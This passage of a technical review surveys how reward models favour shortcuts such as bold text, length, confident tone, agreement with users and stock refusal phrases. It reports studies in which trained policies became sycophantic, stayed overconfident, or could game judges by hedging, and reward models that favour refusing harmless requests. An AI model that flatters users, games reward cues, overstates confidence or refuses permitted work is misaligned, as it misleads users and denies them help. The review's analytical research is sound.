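GRM is the smallest of the four reward models in the five-cue study, and INF is much larger, with 70 billion parameters. INF ranked 96.6 percent of pairs correctly on RewardBench, but on the Hard pairs it did little better than guessing. For all three, style matters about as much as the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer. The Hard pairs vary length and Markdown together, so the accuracies don't show how much each contributes.

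### Bold text, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested formatting cues one at a time. They collected answers that contained a cue, removed it, and had several models compare the two versions, with 200 pairs per cue. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of three reward models and one language model judge favoured the version with the cue, counting a tie as half a win.

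| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |

Bold text is the only cue in the table that all three reward models clearly favoured. It is also the easiest to test in isolation, because deleting the asterisks that mark it leaves every word in place, while turning a list into prose usually takes some rewording. GPT-4 Turbo also favoured emojis, but ArmoRM was close to neutral on them, and FsfairX scored the version without them higher in about 85 percent of pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe FsfairX as unbiased on emojis and exclamation marks, but by their own standard an unbiased model should be near 50 percent,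 so FsfairX is strongly biased against both.

OffsetBias, the successor to FsfairX, had no length effect by RATE's estimates. Yet it favoured lists in 84 percent of pairs, up from 68.5 percent for FsfairX, which a developer who checked only for length would have missed.

These percentages are skew rates, so they have the same limitation as those in the five-cue study. FsfairX favoured bold text in 95.5 percent of matched pairs, but its preference was less consistent among ordinary answers, which also differ in content. Shinoda and colleagues had it score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts and compared the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. When the two had different amounts of bold text, the highest-scoring answer had more 67 percent of the time. For INF, the figure was also 67 percent for bold text but only 51 percent for length, so a reward model can look neutral on length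 and still favour formatting. These are correlations, which may have arisen because better answers contained more bold text.

A reward model can learn a formatting preference from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs and removed every example that contained the formatting under study. A reward model trained on the rest favoured bold text in 57.5 percent of test pairs and lists in 51 percent. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer labelled as chosen. When about 500 of these pairs were included, making up 0.7 percent of the data, the preference rose to 88 percent for bold text and 77.5 percent for lists.

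Such a small number of examples is enough because the two answers in each added pair differ only in format. The reward model can lower its loss on these pairs only by giving format a bonus, and nothing in the rest of the data discourages this. When the researchers added both kinds of pair, 0.7 percent with bold text and 1.4 percent with lists, the rates were 83 percent for bold text and 80 percent for lists. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses the same proportions and reports 89.0 and 92.5 percent.

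Because the test pairs match in content, even a small bonus could produce these percentages. But a small bonus can matter in training, because a policy can add bold text more easily than it can improve an answer, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

### Longer answers to mathematics problems

Fein and colleagues tested whether length can outweigh correctness, using five reward models that also appear in later sections. Three are from Skywork's newer V2 series: Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Each name includes the family of the base language model and the number of parameters in billions. The fourth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, comes from the Allen Institute for AI. These four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking when the study appeared. The fifth, DeBERTa, is an older and much weaker model that the OpenAssistant project released in 2023.

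The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two or three times as long, with more explanation but the same result. On average, the correct solutions had 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the long correct ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, in percent.

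| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

The incorrect solution is the same in both columns, so any change must come from the longer version of the correct one. DeBERTa could not tell correct from incorrect when the solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7 percent on the long solutions reflects a preference for length rather than mathematical ability. The four newer models were much better at telling correct from incorrect, but all of them did worse when the correct solution was long, and AllenAI-Llama-8B fell almost to chance.

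Some loss of score may be fair, since few people want 477 words on a grade-school problem. Fein and colleagues accept this, and ask only that extra words not make a correct answer score lower than an incorrect one. A language model with only 8 billion parameters wrote the long versions, and it may have introduced new mistakes, which a good reward model should penalise.

### Why newer reward models penalise long solutions

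Fein and colleagues suggest that the reversal may be an overcorrection, because the developers of the newer reward models curated their training data to remove the preference for verbose answers. A simpler correction can have the same effect. Shinoda and colleagues applied an existing method that estimates how FsfairX's scores depend on length and subtracts the estimated effect. On RM-Bench, accuracy on the Hard pairs rose from 50 to 80 percent, but accuracy on the Easy pairs fell from 88 to 60 percent because the corrected scores favoured the plainer answer even when it was wrong.

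However, the newer reward models don't penalise length in every test. On RewardBench 2, all five models still tended to score longer answers higher. The rank correlation between length and score, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order, was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had the largest length penalty in the mathematics test, had a correlation of 0.37. These figures pool answers to different prompts, and the longer answers may have been better. When the researchers compared 64 ordinary solutions to the same GSM8K problem, the average correlation was 0.30 for DeBERTa and between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models. The newer models' scores were therefore almost unrelated to ordinary differences in length, even though these models gave lower scores to solutions that had been stretched.

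The newer models may penalise padding (words that add no information) and react little to length itself. This would help explain why the reward models in the five-cue study scored the longer version higher in 60.1 percent of pairs. In that study's example, the longer answer about exercise adds facts, such as a recommended 30 minutes a day. But the two studies used different reward models and different kinds of question, so the type of lengthening may not explain the difference in results. The newer models may instead penalise only extreme length, since 477 words is far more than a typical solution to these problems.

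A better score on a fixed test set doesn't show that a developer has removed a reward model's bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that removing a bias, overcorrecting it and shifting the model's reliance to another cue can all produce the same results on such a test. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on reducing these biases reported enough evidence to tell the three outcomes apart.

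Testing the padding explanation would require two long versions, with the same number of words, of each correct solution: one padded and one with useful content, such as a check of the result. The reward model would be penalising padding if only the padded version lost points, and length if both lost equally.

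## Do reward models penalise hedging and reward confidence?

Most reward models tested so far score an answer lower when it opens by expressing doubt, even when the doubt is justified because the answer is wrong. Several also score an answer higher when it ends with a high confidence rating. Emphatic wording doesn't seem to raise scores, since an older reward model scored "I'm certain it's" below a plain statement.

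Hedging, confident tone and stated confidence are three different cues. A hedging phrase expresses doubt, as in "I'm not entirely sure". A confident tone comes from words that stress certainty, as in "I'm 100% certain". A stated confidence level is a rating attached to the answer, such as "Confidence: 9". A plain, or direct, answer has none of the three. The five-cue study measured vagueness, which is a separate cue because a vague answer leaves out specifics without expressing doubt.

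### How a good reward model would rank hedged answers

Fein and colleagues propose an order for correct and incorrect answers with and without a hedge. If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U an expression of uncertainty, then

r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I).

They expect this order only from a reward model that can do the task, since a model can't follow it without telling right answers from wrong ones.

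*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that helps explain the order Fein and colleagues propose. It showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. People relied on plain openings 86 percent of the time, on emphatic ones 89 percent and on hedged ones just under 10 percent. In later versions of the experiment, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and got nothing for looking it up. Multiplying these points by the reliance rates gives the same order, with an average score of 0.86 for a plain correct answer, about 0.1 for a hedged correct one, about −0.1 for a hedged wrong one and −0.86 for a plain wrong one.

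In this game, hedging a correct answer lowers the reader's score by about 0.77 points, because the hedge prompts people to look up what they have just been told. A reward model that scores the hedged version lower may therefore be right. Wrong answers are a clearer test, because hedging them raises the reader's score by the same amount, which makes a preference for the direct version much harder to defend.

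A reward model may still fail this test because it mistakes the wrong answer for a right one. If an answer has probability p of being right, relying on it scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, while looking it up scores 0. A direct answer therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above one half, so a reward model with no bias against hedging could still favour a direct wrong answer if it rates that answer as more likely right than wrong.

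### Hedged answers to questions with a known answer

Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" for the same question and answer. They used multiple-choice questions from GSM8K, the academic test MMLU, the mixed tasks of BigBench, and PlausibleQA, whose wrong answers are chosen to be believable. The table covers the same five reward models as their length test. The middle columns show the percentage of wrong answers that each model scored higher with the hedge than without it. The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when only the correct answer had the hedge.

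| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 38.9 | 9.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6 | 28.3 | 62.6 | 8.5 | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3 | 6.1 | 23.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 30.6 |

All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers overall and in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. A model that followed the proposed order would score 100 in the middle columns and 0 in the last column.

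Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Fein and colleagues write this figure with a percent sign in their main text, but it is the mean of the five percentage-point falls in the last column. If the four question sets count equally, accuracy fell from about 66 percent to about 44 percent, a relative loss of a third. At 44 percent, a direct wrong answer scores higher than a hedged correct one more often than not. The penalty is therefore large enough to outweigh correctness, whereas even a tiny bonus can produce a skew rate of 100 percent.

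Ignorance of which answer is correct explains only part of this. Fein and colleagues separately examined the questions where a reward model had scored the correct answer below the wrong one when neither was hedged. Those scores imply that the correct answer was doubtful, so hedging it should have raised its score. The three Skywork models still scored the direct version of that answer above the hedged one in 79 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the question set.

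AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA was the only combination of reward model and dataset in which the model preferred hedged wrong answers. It preferred the direct version of a correct answer 85 percent of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 24 percent of the time when it hadn't. So its preference for hedged or direct answers seems to have depended on how likely the answer was to be right, as it should. On GSM8K the same model preferred the direct version more than 99 percent of the time, whether or not it had ranked the answers correctly.

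The experiment uses one hedge, which adds seven words to the answer. Length probably explains little of the penalty, because the newer reward models' scores hardly changed with ordinary differences in length between solutions. But "I'm not entirely sure" is a strong hedge to put before the answer to a school arithmetic problem, and a lighter one such as "probably" might be penalised less. The accuracy loss nearly disappeared when the researchers removed a direction for hedging from the hidden states, using a method explained in a later section.

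### Confident tone

Zhou and colleagues had earlier tested DeBERTa with both hedges and emphatic phrases. They used it to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of X?", where each reply was only an opening like "I think it's". Across 183 question–reply pairs, plain openings averaged 4.03 points, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Emphatic openings scored more than three points lower than plain ones, although people in the trivia game had relied on both about equally often.

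The replies stopped before the answer, so DeBERTa was scoring unfinished sentences, and the large margins may not hold for complete ones. When Fein and colleagues included the answer, DeBERTa had the smallest hedging penalty of the five models.

Language models used as judges favour the same order of styles when the answers are complete. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which judges pick the correct one of two replies to an instruction, after GPT-4o has added phrases that leave the facts unchanged. As a judge, GPT-4o picked the correct reply 93.3 percent of the time when both replies were plain, 90.9 percent when the correct one was emphatic and 88.3 percent when it was hedged. For the much smaller Llama-3-8B, the figures were 77.0, 67.4 and 46.8 percent. This is only indirect evidence about reward models, but it suggests that DeBERTa's lower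 scores for emphasis weren't caused only by unfinished sentences.

These results suggest that a policy optimised for such scores would learn not to say how certain it is. It would still sound confident, because people trust a plain statement almost as much as an emphatic one.

### Stated confidence levels

Reward models show a more direct preference for confidence when it is given as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence rating, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to answers from RewardBench, and explained the scale in an instruction before the prompt. They tested ArmoRM and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained directly on preferences, whose output probabilities can be converted into a reward. When two copies of an answer differed only in the rating, both models consistently favoured the copy with the high rating, whether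 people had chosen or rejected the answer. When the chosen answer had the low rating and the rejected answer had the high one, the models preferred many more rejected answers than before.

As with hedges, a high confidence rating on a good answer is not a fault, so the rejected answers are more informative. But rejected answers in RewardBench aren't always wrong. One that Leng and colleagues show is a sensible paragraph about how to clean a car, ending with "Confidence: 2". A reader could reasonably prefer the same paragraph with a higher rating.

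Fein and colleagues replaced the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favoured particular numbers. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model scored the correct answer highest, and which of the three ratings it preferred on that answer. If the preferred ratings reflect the model's accuracy, it should tend to prefer "high" on the questions it gets right. The rank correlation between preferred rating and correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and zero for DeBERTa, so the relationship was weak at best. A low correlation doesn't by itself show a bias towards high ratings, though, since a model that chose ratings at random would also have a correlation near zero.

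Training a policy gives clearer evidence that the bias matters. Leng and colleagues trained a policy based on Llama 3 with an ordinary reward model, using some prompts that asked for a confidence rating. They then measured calibration error, the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When the policy answered GSM8K questions without showing its working, it was right 10.46 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 89.54 points. These figures add up to 100, as they would if the policy rated its confidence ten out of ten on every question. The same is true on a set of counting questions, where accuracy was 50.3 percent and the error was 49.7 points.

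The policy was already badly overconfident before this training, with a calibration error of 86 points on GSM8K. The reward model therefore didn't create the problem, but it does seem to have maintained it. Leng and colleagues repeated the training with the same prompts and a reward model they had retrained to favour low confidence ratings on rejected answers. On common-sense questions, accuracy was 77 percent with either reward model, but the calibration error was 22 points with the ordinary one and 12 with the retrained one.

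### Do annotators dislike hedges?

Zhou and colleagues examined the four public datasets used to train DeBERTa to find where its preferences came from. Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 percent against 2.72 percent. They conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty, which fits the order of DeBERTa's scores.

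However, hedged answers may have lost because they were worse, since writers tend to hedge when they know less. The imbalance is also too small to explain the 5.9-point gap between DeBERTa's scores for plain and hedged openings. By the calculation used earlier for "Yes, you are right.", odds of 5.02 to 4.47 would justify a penalty of about 0.1 points, or a few tenths if many pairs have hedges on both sides. Most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps the strangeness of a reply that contains no answer.

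*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports that hedging barely affected human judges' accuracy. They were right on 87.3 percent of plain answers and 87.0 percent of hedged ones. But these judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. An annotator who compares two answers without a reference may well take a hedge as a sign that the answer is wrong. Neither study measures how much such annotators would mark down a hedged answer when the content is the same.

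### Open-ended answers

Little work from 2025 or 2026 tests how hedges affect reward models' scores for open-ended answers, such as advice or essays. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests cover only tasks with checkable answers, but they made one small check on the more varied answers in RewardBench 2. It used 257 pairs in which removing the hedging direction changed the reward model's preference. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10. The answers that the unmodified reward models preferred averaged 2.40, and the others averaged 3.29. This is consistent with a hedging penalty on ordinary answers, but the difference is less than one point, and the answers in each pair also differ in content.

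An older result with a language model judge suggests that the effect could be large. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports that Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's replies to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6 percent of comparisons. After hedges were added to GPT-4o's replies, the figure fell to 22.8 percent. Some of these comparisons had two correct replies or none, so the judge couldn't always decide on correctness alone.

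The right score is also harder to define for an essay. If only two of its ten claims deserve a hedge, the four-part order doesn't apply to the essay as a whole. A fairer test would add the same hedge to a well-supported claim in one version and to a doubtful claim in another, and compare the scores. A good reward model would score the second version higher.

Some developers penalise hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, counts words such as "possibly" and "seems" and sets an allowance based on the description's length. Each hedge beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to 61 percent. The penalty is meant to stop a policy from gaming the judge by hedging systematically, which would itself be a shortcut.

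## Do reward models reward agreement with the user?

Reward models often rank an answer first because the user suggested it, even when it is wrong. In the most careful test so far, five reward models switched to the user's wrong answer on 24 to 63 percent of the questions where they had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. The cause is less clear, because the people who label preference data seem to favour agreement only slightly, and often when the user is right.

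### Agreement, error and flattery

If a user writes that the Sun looks white from space, beginning the answer with "Yes, that's right" improves it, because the user is correct. If the user writes that the Sun looks yellow, the same opening endorses a mistake. Flattery is undeserved praise of the user or their work, such as calling a clumsy poem brilliant, and it need not involve a factual claim.

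Researchers use "sycophancy" for both flattery and endorsing a user's mistakes, and some measure it as agreement of any kind. But a reward model that scores "Yes, that's right" higher is using a shortcut only if it does so regardless of whether the user is correct.

### Why the answer has to stay the same

Rewriting the answer works poorly as a test for agreement, because an answer rewritten to agree with a mistaken user also becomes false, so the change in score reflects both agreement and accuracy. The five-cue study mostly avoided this problem by using questions that expressed opinions. Its reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did.

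To test whether a reward model favours agreement, a researcher can keep the answer fixed and change the opinion the user states in the prompt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used the same idea to test AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked the assistants to comment on a passage and added either "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". Claude 2 praised an explanation of the Sun's colour when the user liked it, but found a flawed premise in the same text when the user disliked it.

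With a reward model, the test needs two answers, because each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. Let A be the right answer and B a wrong one, let x be the plain question, and let x′ be the question followed by "I think the answer is B". The effect of the suggestion is the change in B's margin over A:

[r(x′, B) − r(x′, A)] − [r(x, B) − r(x, A)].

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0 on the plain question, but with the suggestion A scores 4.0 and B scores 4.5. The rise in both scores may mean nothing, but B went from 1 point behind A to 0.5 points ahead, so the suggestion raised B's score by 1.5 points relative to A's.

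### Do people prefer answers that match their beliefs?

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the origin of sycophancy in human preferences. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then fitted

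P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features as the margin. The weights α were estimated with Bayesian logistic regression, which starts by assuming that each weight is probably close to zero and then uses the data to produce a range of plausible values for it. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3 percent of human choices on pairs it had not seen, compared with about 72 percent for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

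Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer won. This held when the researchers left out parts of the data or individual features, although an authoritative tone predicted more in some versions. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. These effects were all small, with no single feature changing the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 percent. That corresponds to a weight of about 0.24 points, compared with the 1.4 points that the planted phrase "Yes, you are right." could earn in the earlier example.

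The belief feature is also broader than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so giving a vegetarian a meat-free recipe counts as agreement. The regression gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. Because truthfulness is a separate feature, this weight measures the effect of agreement between answers that GPT-4 considered equally truthful. It may therefore reflect agreement with users' tastes and wishes more than with their factual errors.

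### Optimising against a preference model

Next, Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The reward model's training data included some of these comparisons. They used best-of-n sampling, which meant generating n answers to each prompt with an earlier Claude model, up to 32, and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. If the reward model mainly rewarded agreement, sycophancy should have increased with n. Instead, two forms of it decreased: adopting the user's answer to a factual question, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

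By contrast, as Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to adjust its feedback to what the user liked. Another model, also trained with reinforcement learning but against a different reward model, became more likely to adjust its feedback in this way and to adopt users' answers, but showed no clear trend in repeating mistakes about poems.

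*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) contains a theorem that helps explain these mixed results. Optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the policy's high-scoring answers, so the outcome depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for agreement and 1 point for correctness, and the user is wrong. If the policy often writes correct answers, best-of-n will select those and sycophancy will fall, despite the bonus for agreement. If the policy almost never writes a correct answer, best-of-n will usually select an answer that agrees with the user, and sycophancy will rise. A fall in sycophancy therefore doesn't show that the reward model lacks this shortcut.

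In a more informative comparison, Sharma and colleagues changed only the reward model's input. They added a short exchange before the prompt in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-n sampling then consistently selected less sycophantic answers from the same 32 candidates. The reward model could evidently distinguish many of the more truthful answers, but gave truthfulness less weight without the request. Some of the difference is legitimate, since a user who asks for bluntness should get blunter answers.

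The researchers also used the reward model to score replies to users who stated one of 266 misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user to a simple correction 95 percent of the time. This comparison favours the agreeing reply, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the error, it usually scored higher, but the agreeing reply still won 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 rated as likely to be true. The reward model may have made the same factual error, in which case its preference on these misconceptions would not show a bias towards agreement.

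### Wrong suggestions on questions the model gets right

Fein and colleagues tested each reward model only on multiple-choice questions for which it scored the right answer highest when the user suggested no answer. This excluded questions the model would have got wrong anyway. They then added "I think the answer is …" to the user's message, with either a wrong or the right answer, and recorded how often the reward model preferred the suggested one. They used the same reward models and question sets as in their hedging test.

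| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agrees with a right suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |

Because of the restriction, no model could have preferred the wrong answer simply because it already scored that answer higher. If the suggestion had no effect, every model would have 0 in the first column and 100 in the second.

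Some of the original right answers may have been correct only by chance, though, and almost any change to the prompt could overturn those. This probably explains much of DeBERTa's result, since it stopped ranking the right answer first in about 40 percent of cases even when the user endorsed that answer. The same happened in only 0.4 percent of cases for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 4.1 percent for Skywork-Qwen-8B, so unstable rankings are unlikely to explain why wrong suggestions changed so many of these two models' rankings.

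A reward model might also be treating the user's suggestion as evidence of which answer is correct. Suppose it gives the right answer a 40 percent chance of being correct and one of the three wrong answers a 30 percent chance, and that users suggest the right answer half the time and each wrong answer a sixth of the time. A user is then three times as likely to suggest an answer when it is right as when another answer is right. If the user suggests that wrong answer, its odds against the right one rise from 3:4 to 9:4, so it is reasonable for the model to prefer it. Fein and colleagues exclude questions that the reward model got wrong, but not those it got right with little certainty.

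If reward models use suggestions as evidence, they should follow them most when they are least certain. Four of the five models agreed with wrong suggestions most often on the GSM8K mathematics questions, where the answers are given without working and are hard to check. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the rate was 76 percent on GSM8K and 27 percent on PlausibleQA. On all four question sets, this model was also more likely to accept a right suggestion after ranking the answers incorrectly than to accept a wrong one after ranking them correctly. DeBERTa showed the opposite pattern on all four. AllenAI-Llama-8B therefore seems to combine the suggestion with its own ranking of the answers, though it still gives the suggestion too much weight on questions it can answer. A later section describes how an attempt to remove agreement from the hidden states also removed some useful agreement.

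*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that language models also adopt wrong answers attributed to sources other than the user, and do so more often when the prompt describes the source as more accurate. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often. The study tested language models answering questions, so its results may not apply to reward models, but the same design would show whether a reward model favors the user's claims in particular or any claim in the prompt. The prompt "I don't think the answer is B" would also be a useful control, because it contains the words "the answer is B" without endorsing B. A reward model that still moved towards B would be responding to the repeated words.

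### What preference data reward

If annotators prefer answers that flatter them, reward models could have learned from the labels to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), taking into account whether the user was right. They used three datasets with different judges. In HH-RLHF, paid workers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, the users vote. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

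The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left about 42,000. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged each claim (for example, as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable) and then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The agreement gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

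Ties were the most common result, with the two answers equally agreeable in 40 percent of HH-RLHF pairs, 52 percent of Chatbot Arena pairs and 70 percent of Community Alignment pairs. The table shows the gaps in percentage points for all pairs and for some types of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
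| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many of the largest gaps are for valid claims, where agreeing is usually the right response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support a general preference for flattery. But the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where the voter is the person who made the claim. That estimate may be imprecise, because the researchers reported any group with more than 100 pairs. Even in Chatbot Arena, the gap was −3.5 points for invalid claims by users who seemed open to criticism.

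The researchers also flagged answers that agreed with the user when they should have challenged them. Preferred answers had this flag slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Ideally, preferred answers would have it less often, because a good annotator should reject an answer that endorses a mistake when the other answer doesn't and the two are otherwise equal. In pairs where only one answer had the flag, people chose that answer 58 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 percent in Chatbot Arena and 50 percent in Community Alignment.

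Annotators chose the opposite error less often. When only one answer wrongly challenged the user, they chose that answer 41, 26 and 39 percent of the time. The answers in a pair also differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the annotators' reaction to the error. The grader was also too strict. It disagreed with the human majority on 24 of 299 test answers, each time flagging an answer that the majority considered acceptable. Some of the agreement that the grader marked as wrong and annotators chose may therefore have been fine.

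The original claim holds only in a narrower form. These labels reward warranted agreement and discourage unwarranted challenges, but they do little to discourage unwarranted agreement. A reward model that often can't tell whether the user is right could therefore learn to favour agreement in general, just as it could learn to favour the planted phrase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't train a reward model on the labels they examined. A direct test would be to train one reward model on pairs with valid claims and another on pairs without user claims, then give both the wrong-suggestion test.

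Labels from AI judges could add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness, they had chosen as likely to favour sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on scores from a judge using these instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent when the instructions favoured the opposite values. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

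## Do reward models reward refusals for their wording?

The published evidence doesn't settle this. Some reward models prefer refusals even when the request is harmless, but the tests showing this preference change both what the answer does and how it is worded. Only RewardBench and *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provide evidence about reward models themselves. The other studies concern chat models and safety classifiers, which learn from similar data.

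### Why a stock phrase predicts the label

In harmlessness preference data, many pairs contain one answer that refuses a harmful request and one that complies. Annotators should choose the refusal, which usually opens with some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024) found that words such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" consistently come within the first few tokens of the safe answers used to train chat models. The trained models write the same way. Across 800 harmful requests, a small Llama 3 chat model produced 480 answers with refusal words, 478 of which had them within the first five tokens. For a larger version, the count was 441 out of 443. If a chat model writes the answers for a preference dataset, the dataset will have the same pattern.

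Suppose the phrase appears only in the chosen answer in 95 percent of such pairs, and only in the rejected answer in the other 5 percent. By the earlier calculation for "Yes, you are right.", a reward model that couldn't judge harm at all would minimise its loss by adding log 19, or about 2.9 points, for the phrase. That is about twice the bonus in the earlier example.

Adding ordinary helpfulness data may not correct this. If both answers to a harmless request are helpful, neither contains the phrase, so the pair doesn't train the reward model to lower the bonus. Only pairs in which a refusal is the rejected answer would do that. RewardBench includes two versions of Zephyr, a chat model trained directly on preferences, that differ only in how the developers filtered the preference data. On one set of harmful prompts, the alpha version preferred the refusal 79.2 percent of the time and the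 beta version 61.7 percent. Lambert and colleagues attribute alpha's better safety result to the removal of refusals from its data. This makes sense if most of the removed refusals were rejected answers, because training on them would have lowered the score of refusals in general.

A reward model could also learn to favour the phrase only after certain prompts. That would be less of a problem if it recognised harmful requests by their meaning, but it might rely on alarming words instead. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts "How do I blow up a house?" with "How do I blow up a balloon?" A model that relies on the words "blow up" will treat both as dangerous.

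*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety classifiers can also rely on refusal wording and label a harmful answer as harmless because it contains a refusal phrase.

### A crossed test

To separate wording from conduct, a researcher needs four answers to each prompt. For the balloon question, they could be:

| | With the stock phrase | Without it |
|---|---|---|
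| Declines | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. A balloon can burst and hurt your eyes, so please leave it alone. | A balloon can burst and hurt your eyes, so please leave it alone. |
| Helps | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Stretch the balloon, hold its neck to your lips and blow. | Stretch the balloon, hold its neck to your lips and blow. |

A script can insert the phrase, so the two answers in each row are otherwise identical. The researcher then does the same for harmful prompts.

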